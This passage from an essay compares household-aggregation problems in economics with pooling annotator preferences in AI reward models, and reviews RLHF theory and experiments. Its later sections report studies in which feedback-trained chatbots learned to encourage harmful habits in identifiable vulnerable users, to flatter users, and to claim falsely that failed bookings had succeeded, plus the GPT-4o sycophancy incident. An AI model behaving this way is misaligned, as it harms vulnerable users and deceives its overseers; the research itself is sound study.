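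Debortoli and Galí tested how well it works by building three HANK models of increasing complexity and looking for a simple counterpart to each. At first they held the real interest rate fixed, except when studying changes in the rate itself, so that the central bank's reactions would not affect the comparison.

In Debortoli and Galí's simplest HANK model, households face income risk but never run into a borrowing limit. A model with a single representative household approximates this one well. When Debortoli and Galí simulated interest-rate shocks, output was 1.22 times as volatile in the HANK model as in the representative-household model, and the two output series had a correlation of 0.97. Households in the HANK model save more when their future looks riskier, but this precautionary saving changes noticeably only among the poor, who account for little of total consumption. Rognlie pointed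 out that the gap between the models widens when shocks last longer. Debortoli and Galí reply that the gap is still only about a tenth the size of the response to the shock.

The next HANK model has a tighter borrowing limit, and 30% of households are at that limit at any time. The standard two-type model, in which 30% of households live on wages alone, approximates it poorly. After a cut in interest rates, output in the two-type model initially responds almost three times as strongly as in the HANK model. After an improvement in technology, output falls in the two-type model but rises slightly in the HANK model.

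The standard model fails because it misrepresents the finances of hand-to-mouth households. In the full model, these households have debts, so changes in interest rates affect them directly, and they also receive some of the firms' profits. When a rate cut raises wages, it lowers profits, which offsets part of these households' gain. When technology improves, firms need fewer hours of work, so wages fall and profits rise. Households that live on wages alone lose from this, but those in the full model gain slightly.

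Debortoli and Galí therefore gave their hand-to-mouth households a constant debt, productivity at 56% of the average, and 78% of an average household's share of profits. The corrected model follows the full model closely. Under interest-rate shocks, the two output series are almost perfectly correlated and their volatilities differ by only 10%. Under technology shocks, the correlation is 0.998. The volatilities differ by a factor of nearly two, but the movements are tiny in both models. When Debortoli and Galí tightened the borrowing limit until half the households had reached it, both models' predictions shifted in the same way.

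In the most realistic version, households can sell shares at a cost, so some hand-to-mouth households are wealthy. Output now falls when technology improves, instead of rising, because the extra profits stay in shares. A simple model with unconstrained, wealthy hand-to-mouth and poor hand-to-mouth households reproduces this reversal and matches the full model reasonably well.

So a few types may be enough to represent a population, but we have to know which types and how each is exposed. A model with the right share of hand-to-mouth households could still get even the direction of the response wrong. Debortoli and Galí took most of the numbers for their simple models from the full ones. Johannes Wieland, who also discussed the paper, objected that a shortcut is of little use if we have to solve the full model to calibrate it. Debortoli and Galí replied that economists could estimate the numbers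 directly from data instead. That seems feasible for debts and incomes, which surveys record, but they did not try it.

### A central bank that hides the differences

The models behaved much more alike when Debortoli and Galí had the central bank follow a realistic policy rule, raising interest rates when inflation or output rose and lowering them when either fell. Models with one, two, three or many types of household then produced paths of output that were hard to tell apart.

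In these models, differences between households affect how much people want to buy, but not how much the economy can produce without pushing inflation up or down. Inflation changes only when output departs from that level or people expect it to. A central bank that keeps inflation at zero therefore keeps output at the same level in every version of the model. Debortoli and Galí prove this.

The paper also gives the limits of this result. The interest rate that the central bank has to set can differ between versions of the model, and so can the distribution of consumption. If household differences also affect production, the proposition no longer holds. The versions agree on the total only because an institution monitors it and keeps correcting it. Without such an institution, I would not expect a population to behave like its average for this reason.

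### The evidence in 2025

Auclert and colleagues reviewed this research using a HANK model simpler than Kaplan and Violante's. It has one kind of asset, and it produces a realistic marginal propensity to consume of 20% per quarter because some households are much less patient than others.

They report that the models give very similar results for changes in interest rates. If the government has no debt, a rate change has exactly the same effect on output whether the model has one representative household, two types of household or a full distribution of households. Households with high propensities to consume respond more to income but less to interest rates, and in this case the two differences cancel. With a realistic amount of government debt, a rate cut raises output slightly more in the model with the full distribution than in the one with a representative household.

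This seems to contradict Kaplan and Violante, who found a much larger response in the representative-agent model. Part of the difference probably comes from how the models treat government budgets. When interest rates fall, the government pays less on its debt, and Auclert and colleagues assume that it immediately passes the savings on as tax cuts, which hand-to-mouth households spend. When they let taxes adjust slowly, as Kaplan and Violante do, the effect on output is weaker. Moll, who helped to develop HANK models, thought that they offered few precise lessons about interest-rate policy that hold generally (*Research Agenda*, 2020). The studies do agree that changes in interest rates work mostly through people's incomes in HANK models, and mostly through their willingness to postpone spending in RANK models.

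The models still give very different results for tax cuts funded by borrowing. Auclert and colleagues simulated a tax cut that starts at 1% of national output and fades over time, with the debt repaid through later taxes. With a representative household, output does not change. With two types of household, output rises during the tax cut and falls once taxes go up, and the gains and losses cancel out over the whole period. With a full distribution of households, the initial rise is larger, and output stays high even after taxes begin to rise, because many households save part of the money and spend it over the following years. When only the richest households get the tax cut and later pay for it, the rise in output is smaller at first but lasts longer.

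A model with two types of household therefore misses the timing of spending, because a hand-to-mouth household spends everything immediately and an unconstrained one spends almost nothing. Debortoli and Galí acknowledge this and describe the evidence as mixed. Norwegian lottery winners spent about half of their winnings at first and kept spending more than usual for several years, which a two-type model cannot reproduce. Studies of the 2008 American tax rebates found that households spent less than 30% at first and little after a few months, which such a model can match more easily.

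Gains on shares are another problem for simple models. People spend much less of a gain on shares than of extra wages, and Auclert and colleagues know of no simple model that matches both figures. Their full model does, because share gains go mostly to wealthy households, which spend less of any extra money they receive. The covariance between households' gains and their propensity to spend therefore matters here too.

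Some uncertainty remains about how income risk changes over the business cycle. If recessions make people's incomes less secure, households save more as a precaution, which deepens the recession. Debortoli and Galí left this effect out, and they accept that including it would make household differences more important. Auclert and colleagues find the effect plausible but hard to model. In their simulations, a moderate amount of it amplifies the response to interest rates, but with slightly more, the model no longer gives a unique prediction.

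Looking at which households cut back can help economists work out why total spending fell. Kaplan and Violante simulated three causes of a sudden fall: households become more patient, banks tighten their lending, or incomes become riskier. All three greatly reduce total consumption and lower interest rates, so economists could not easily distinguish them using national statistics alone. But greater patience reduces spending fairly evenly across households, whereas tighter lending reduces it most among those already in debt.

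## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers who merge annotators' comparisons know how often each response beat each other response, but not who chose what, just as an economist who has only national totals can't see individual choices. The first of the four premises is that the merged comparisons are enough to recover average utility.

### Ranking by comparisons won

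Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the standard method recovers instead. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an old voting rule. A response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

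$$\text{Borda}(x) = \text{the mean of } P(x \text{ beats } y) \text{ over all options } y$$

The best-fitting scores predict, for every response, the same number of wins as it has in the data. If response x has a higher score than response z, the Bradley–Terry formula gives x a better chance than z against any given opponent, so x must also have won more often. This holds if the reward model can give each response any score and annotators compare all pairs equally often.

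If everyone had the same tastes, the response with the highest utility would also win the most comparisons, but it may not when tastes differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose what they prefer, a response's Borda score is its average percentile, which is the share of options each person values less than that response, averaged over people. Someone's favourite therefore counts the same whether it is slightly better than the alternatives or would change that person's life.

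One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Mentioning the grant gives higher average utility, because it slightly inconveniences the majority but matters a great deal to the poorer students. However, most of the students giving feedback prefer answers that leave it out, so the trained chatbot mentions it less often.

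Borda scores and average utility sometimes produce the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible when the departures are careless mistakes, but it fails for the Pell Grant because income affects how much students value information about the grant far more than it affects their views on other advice.

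With three or more options, the Borda score also depends on which alternatives the annotators happen to see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

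Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the responses that developers sample for comparison, and the other two are equally common, response 2 also gets the highest score. At 4%, response 1 gets the highest score, although nobody's tastes have changed and response 3 is nobody's favourite. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They used how often each political group chose an answer to estimate how much the group valued it, then calculated Borda scores under different sampling proportions. Changing the proportions could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 of those. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough. This suggests that the problem is not confined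 to contrived examples, but I would not read the 20% as an error rate for reward models, because survey answers are not chatbot responses and the estimates rest on an assumed model of choice.

The Borda score can also favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries get the highest score because they win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the others.

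### A minority with strong preferences

Real annotators do not always pick what they prefer, so Gölz and colleagues give each user their own Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{user picks } x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

Here $u$ is again the user's utility, from 0 to 1, and β is a number the paper calls the temperature. The higher β is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer.

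Suppose β is 5 and there are two responses, a and b. A minority of users value a at 1 and b at 0, and pick a 99.3% of the time. The rest value a at 0 and b at 0.1, and pick b 62.2% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split (49.3 percentage points against 12.2). Choice rates can't exceed 100%, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference barely changes the data.

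| Minority's share of users | Comparisons won by a | Average utility of a | Average utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 50% | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| 15% | 47% | 0.150 | 0.085 |

When the minority makes up 19.9% of users, a and b each win half the comparisons, although a's average utility is about 2.5 times b's. At 15%, a wins 47% of comparisons and the reward model gives it the lower score, although its average utility is still almost twice as high. The reward model ranks the two responses wrongly when the minority is between about 9% and 20% of users. Below 9%, b has the higher average utility.

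*The Sign Estimator* describes this bias as unequal weighting of people. When utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers an average of people's preferences that gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable. People with stronger preferences choose more predictably and so get less weight, which means that doubling the strength of someone's preferences less than doubles their effect on the fit.

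Discounting strong preferences may sometimes be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the standard method discounts a fanatic and a student who needs financial aid in the same way, so a developer who wants to limit the influence of fanatics should do so deliberately.

### Why more comparisons do not help

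Collecting more data won't correct the bias if each comparison comes from a different, anonymous person, because a quite different population could also have produced the 47-to-53 result. Suppose every user values b just 0.024 more than a. With the same temperature, a again wins 47% of comparisons, but now b has the higher average utility. The two populations produce exactly the same data, however much we collect, so any method that ranks the responses correctly for one must rank them wrongly for the other.

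Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for people who always choose their favourite. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the probability of a choice changes smoothly with the strength of preference. With at least two options and two types of user, no method can always recover the ranking of the options by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

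They also identified the main piece of missing information. For each user, let Δ be β times the difference between the utilities of a and b, and let $\bar\Delta$ be its average over users. If σ is the function that turns such a gap into a probability, then

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)$$

The first term describes one user with average tastes. The second depends on the variance of Δ, which measures how much users differ, and on $\sigma''$, the curvature of σ. The curvature is negative when the average user prefers a, so disagreement reduces a's share of wins. The standard method leaves out the second term, much as a representative-household model leaves out the covariance between payments and spending.

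In the example with a 15% minority, a single user with average tastes would pick option a 58% of the time. The variance term lowers this to 50.5%, and the true figure is 47%. So the variance accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 58% and 47%, and the rest comes from finer details of how tastes are distributed.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot recover this variance from anonymous data either. But knowing that the same person made two of the choices is enough to recover it. Suppose each annotator compares a and b twice, deciding afresh each time. In the population with the 15% minority, someone who picked a the first time picks it again 57% of the time, because that person is more likely than a random user to belong to the minority. In the population where everyone slightly prefers b, the figure stays at 47%.

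The impossibility result also doesn't apply if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, as they are in many standard economic models. *The Sign Estimator* proves that under this assumption, the response that wins most comparisons in a pair also has the higher average utility. The usual Bradley–Terry fit can still be biased, so the paper proposes replacing its loss function with one that counts only whether the model predicts the winner of each comparison. The 15% minority violates the symmetry assumption because those users are far from the average in one direction and nobody is equally far in the other.

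*The Sign Estimator* tested how often such errors occur with more realistic preferences, using simulated personas modelled on real people. The standard method disagreed with the true average preference on 12% of comparisons, against 8% for the paper's proposed method. Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on conversations relabelled by three artificial types of user who liked responses of different lengths. The reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, rising to 93.9% when every type of user labelled each pair. In both simulations, taking account of disagreement improved agreement with the true average by about four percentage points. These errors are much smaller than the theory allows, though the researchers chose the populations and could have chosen harder ones.

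People can also disagree because developers gave them different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on the merged data. The harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, so developers could not have used it instead. But a model trained on the merged data could prefer a harmful answer for its helpfulness, even when annotators judging harmlessness would strongly object to it.

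### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

Their lower bound applies to every method. They extend the two-response example by adding many more responses like b, which the majority values slightly and the minority not at all. They choose the size of the minority so that every comparison is a tie. The special response a has a much higher average utility than the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so any method can only guess. If each user makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

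$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

At a temperature of 5, the bound is 2.53, slightly more than the ratio of 2.5 in the example. To find a realistic temperature, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. This gives a temperature of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, so no method can guarantee more than 43% of the best possible average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound.

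RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is greater than the bound but at most the bound's square, which is about 5.5 at a temperature of 4.6. At very high temperatures, its distortion is at least about β, twice the lower bound.

These figures depend on utilities having a maximum. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70% of users mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer another. The majority's option wins 51% of comparisons however strong the minority's preference is, so the loss could be arbitrarily large if utilities had no maximum.

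### Responses that annotators rarely compare

The most alarming result in Gölz and colleagues' paper concerns full RLHF, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Their construction uses three responses, and the numbers below illustrate it at a temperature of 5.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
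| Comparisons won against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

When people compare a and b directly, they choose a 71% of the time. But suppose that c appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as either a or b. The reward model then learns about a and b almost entirely from comparisons with c, which both rarely win. b wins slightly more often than a because its few supporters almost always choose it over c, so the reward model gives b the higher score.

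This would not matter if the trained model could give c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But Gölz and colleagues suppose that the starting model gives a and b about equally often and almost never gives c. They let the trained model differ from it just enough to choose freely between a and b, but not enough to give c more than rarely. Training therefore shifts the model to b, and users get less than a sixth of the average utility they would have got from a.

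The ratio of a's average utility to b's grows exponentially with the temperature β. The minority's share can shrink roughly in proportion to $e^{-\beta}$ and still push b ahead of a. b's average utility shrinks with that share, while a's falls only as 1/β. At a temperature of 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and a is then worth 500 times as much as b on average. If developers can also choose which responses to pair with each other, instead of drawing each one independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

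The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues noted this and left open what happens when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

### The 2026 reply

Nika Haghtalab, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the question with three other researchers in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning that developers cap extreme scores. They express the mismatch as B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives it. The distortion is proportional to β times B in a typical range of penalty strengths, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

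If the comparisons are drawn from the starting model's own outputs, the distortion is at most proportional to β. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, so the paper describes RLHF as near-optimal in this case. If the comparisons come from a different distribution, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

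The two papers do not contradict each other, because the first shows that a disaster is possible and the reply shows that it requires very strange data. In the three-response example, c is worth so much that even a small chance of getting it would make up for choosing b over a. At a temperature of 5, c adds less to average utility than b does only if the starting model gives c less than about once in a trillion responses. As the temperature rises, c must become so rare that B grows exponentially, and so does a distortion proportional to β times B.

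I find the reply convincing on this point, but its summary for general readers is slightly too optimistic. According to the summary, RLHF with matching distributions can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The mathematical guarantee is weaker, because it compares RLHF with the best that any method can guarantee given such data. At a temperature of 4.6, even the best method may lose more than half of the achievable average utility. Both papers also analyse worst cases, so neither shows how much a typical population loses.

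Real comparisons match the starting model if annotators compare fresh outputs from the model that developers are about to train, but they may not if developers reuse an existing dataset. In the PRISM example about the South African president that Liu and colleagues use, one response came from Flan-T5-XXL and the other from GPT-4. Training a third model on such comparisons would introduce some mismatch, though probably nothing like one in a trillion.

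### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far the reward model could give each response whatever score fitted best. In practice it has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They prove that a linear reward model fitted in the standard way can score one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. This can happen even when annotators compare every pair of responses and a linear model could represent each annotator's preferences.

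*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem with a smaller example, which we can put in terms of two features, detail and politeness. Suppose all annotators care ten times as much about politeness as about detail. Response a is far more detailed than b and equally polite. Response c is very slightly less detailed than b and very slightly more polite, so everyone prefers c to b.

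Now suppose something limits the total size of the weights. Two of the three comparisons, a with b and a with c, involve a large difference in detail. The reward model fits them best by putting nearly all its weight on detail. The difference between b and c is so small that getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the reward model scores b above c.

In this example the limit on the weights is imposed from outside, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some annotators prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large gap between the two scores fits one group very badly. The best fit therefore keeps the scores close together, which restricts the weights. In the counterexample by Ge and colleagues, two groups disagree about most pairs, and the resulting compromise misranks one of the pairs they agree on.

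A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width if their weights are bounded. For polynomials, their counterexamples need more responses as the degree rises. A model that can give each response any score does respect unanimous preferences, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the compared responses differ equally in every direction and by equal amounts. No real dataset looks like this, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully.

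The failure resembles Jerison's example of a representative consumer who disagrees with both real consumers, but in that example nobody chose directly between the two totals. Here the annotators compared the two responses and all preferred the same one, yet the reward model scores the other higher because doing so fits other comparisons better.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes rare as the number of annotators grows, and think the result is more relevant when developers combine a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they combine the views of many people. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard linear fit on artificial and real preference data, which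 is some evidence that the violations are not purely hypothetical, at least for linear models.

### Whose feedback, and what developers do with it

These results all assume that the annotators are a fair sample of the users. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much it matters who the annotators are. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

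Some of the disagreement was related to gender, politics and race. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization to train seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's feedback had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Training on a group's views about one quality had no significant effect on the other.

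Technical choices mattered at least as much. The table compares their effects on toxicity.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct Preference Optimization instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. In every row, the option named first gave the less toxic model.

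The majority-voting result is the most relevant to pooled feedback. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while training on the majority vote reduced it by 0.158. When Ali and colleagues instead averaged the ratings of each response, which also leaves one rating per response, toxicity fell by 0.229. Most of the advantage of keeping every rating therefore seems to come from information about strength and disagreement that a majority vote discards, though some could come from having more training examples. Using only responses on which everyone agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, but this also left far less data.

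Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every model's results by the same standard. Its scores agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time, but they don't measure which model each group would rather use. A model trained on conservatives' feedback may be less emotionally aware by GPT-4o-mini's standard and still suit conservatives better. The experiment therefore does not show which combination of annotators and technical decisions would give users the highest average utility, though it does show that the choice of annotators changes the model and that apparently neutral technical decisions can change it more.

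Developers could remove many of these problems by recruiting annotators who resemble their users, recording which choices came from the same person and asking how strongly people feel. But even a perfect estimate of average utility would establish only the first premise. The premises about uneven effects, interaction between users and change after deployment would still be untested.

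## Uneven responses and small groups of heavily affected users

Suppose a developer has solved the problems in the last section and knows exactly how much people value an assistant, or how long they use it, on average. The second premise is that effects are even enough across users for this average to determine the total effect. This premise can be false even if users don't influence each other.

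### Equal averages, unequal harm

Developers can measure hours of use much more easily than harm, so they may want to infer one from the other. Let $h(x)$ be the harm to someone who spends $x$ hours a week with an assistant. If every extra hour does at least as much harm as the one before, mathematicians call $h$ convex, and Jensen's inequality applies:

$$\text{mean of } h(x) \;\ge\; h(\text{mean of } x)$$

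A population with uneven use then suffers at least as much harm as one in which everybody spends the average time. If each extra hour does less harm than the one before, it suffers at most as much. The two amounts are equal for every pattern of use only if $h$ is a straight line.

An approximation gives the size of the gap:

$$\text{mean of } h(x) \approx h(\bar x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h''(\bar x)\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

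The average effect across users is roughly the effect at the mean number of hours plus half the curvature times the variance in hours. This correction has the same form as the one for annotator disagreement in the previous section, except that it uses variation in hours rather than in tastes.

Two hypothetical assistants have a million users each. Everyone spends 2 hours a week with the first. With the second, 98% of users spend 1 hour and 2% spend 51. The average is 2 hours in both cases, but the variance is 0 for the first and 49 for the second. The table gives the average harm per user under different assumptions about $h$.

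| Harm to one user | Everyone spends 2 hours | 98% spend 1 hour, 2% spend 51 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per hour | 2 | 2 |
| The square of the hours | 4 | 53 |
| One unit above 20 hours, otherwise none | 0 | 0.02 |

In the second row the approximation is exact, since 4 plus 49 is 53. In the last row, the second assistant harms 20,000 users per million and the first harms nobody. But the approximation predicts no harm from either assistant, because an extra minute makes no difference to someone who spends 2 hours.

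For a harm with a threshold, a developer needs to know how many people are past it, and the mean and variance together are not enough to determine that. If about 7.5% of users spent 26.5 hours a week and the rest spent none, the mean would still be about 2 and the variance about 49, but roughly 75,000 users per million would be over the limit.

Nobody has measured how harm from chatbots varies with the amount of use, though some evidence hints that heavy use is riskier. OpenAI lists long conversations among the situations where ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. These conversations were about twice as long when the chatbot claimed to love or care for the user, or misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. Of the 185 first-hand and second-hand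 reports collected in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 55% described delusions and 23% described intensive use.

These people came forward because something had gone wrong, so we can't use their reports to estimate how risk changes with hours of use. Some may have used the chatbot heavily because they were already unwell. If the heaviest users are the most easily harmed, total harm exceeds what the averages suggest by the covariance term from the household models.

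### How training can find a small group

A developer who tests an assistant on 50 random users has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Even if one or two members take part, their ratings barely affect the average. How much such a small group affects training depends on whether the assistant can recognise its members.

Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 out of 10 and encouragement of a harmful habit 2. The other 2% rate the good advice 5 and the encouragement 9.

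| What the assistant does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 8.02 |

If the assistant can't tell users apart, good advice earns the higher average rating as long as the vulnerable group makes up less than 60% of users. If the assistant can tell them apart, it earns the highest average by encouraging the vulnerable group, however small that group is. The group's size affects only how much the average rises. A developer watching the average would see a rise of 0.08 and might take it for a small improvement.

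*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such a strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Simulated users, mostly played by the same model, rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on them, and repeated the process with the updated assistant.

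In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or violent urges. At first, all of them rewarded the chatbot for supporting what they wanted to do, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage them. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised keeping a close eye on the inventory.

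Williams and colleagues then made most of the users "non-gameable", meaning that they gave higher ratings to sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest normally.

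Because the notes all but identified the gameable users, the researchers also tested less obvious cues, with gameable users now making up half the population. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to identify gameable users from the conversation. Its targeting was less accurate, but 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

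Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, did not help much. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, the assistant trained without filtering learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and the one trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking.

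The experiment shows that rewarding a model for user approval can be enough to produce targeting. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in real products, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond and approval was the only reward. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users plausibly gives feedback like this. They also point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

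### When users' wishes are hidden

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model can't easily tell what each user wants. The researchers used RLVER, a published method for training empathetic chatbots that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In RLVER's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on each mixture.

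They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure unchanged, and each increase of 10 percentage points in their share raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

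The trained models could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but they sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty did not noticeably help. Among at-fault posters, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not.

The result changed when users stated their goals during training. The model then sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the other at-fault posters. This is close to what Williams and colleagues found.

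The two experiments suggest that the harm depends on how much a model knows about its users. When the model can't tell what users want, a small group has a small effect on everybody. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, a 2% minority would raise endorsement by less than one percentage point, and the average would describe that change well. When the model can identify the minority, nearly all of the effect falls on its members, and the average hardly changes. Both studies used simulated users and mostly small models, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to commercial chatbots.

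*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with real users in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values.

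These ratings could push a model toward harmful responses if developers trained on them directly. But Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful responses, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The answers it chose were harmful about as often as the answers in general, so it gave little protection but did not favour harmful ones the way the simulated thumbs-up training did.

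### What the GPT-4o tests missed

OpenAI has also explained why its tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The update included a reward based on users' ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The A/B tests lacked the measurements needed to show the problem in enough detail. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.

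OpenAI also said it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery may do no harm in an answer about a holiday itinerary, but it could be dangerous for someone thinking of stopping their medication. An average thumbs-up rate gives both conversations the same weight. After the incident, the company committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users to report problems before a release.

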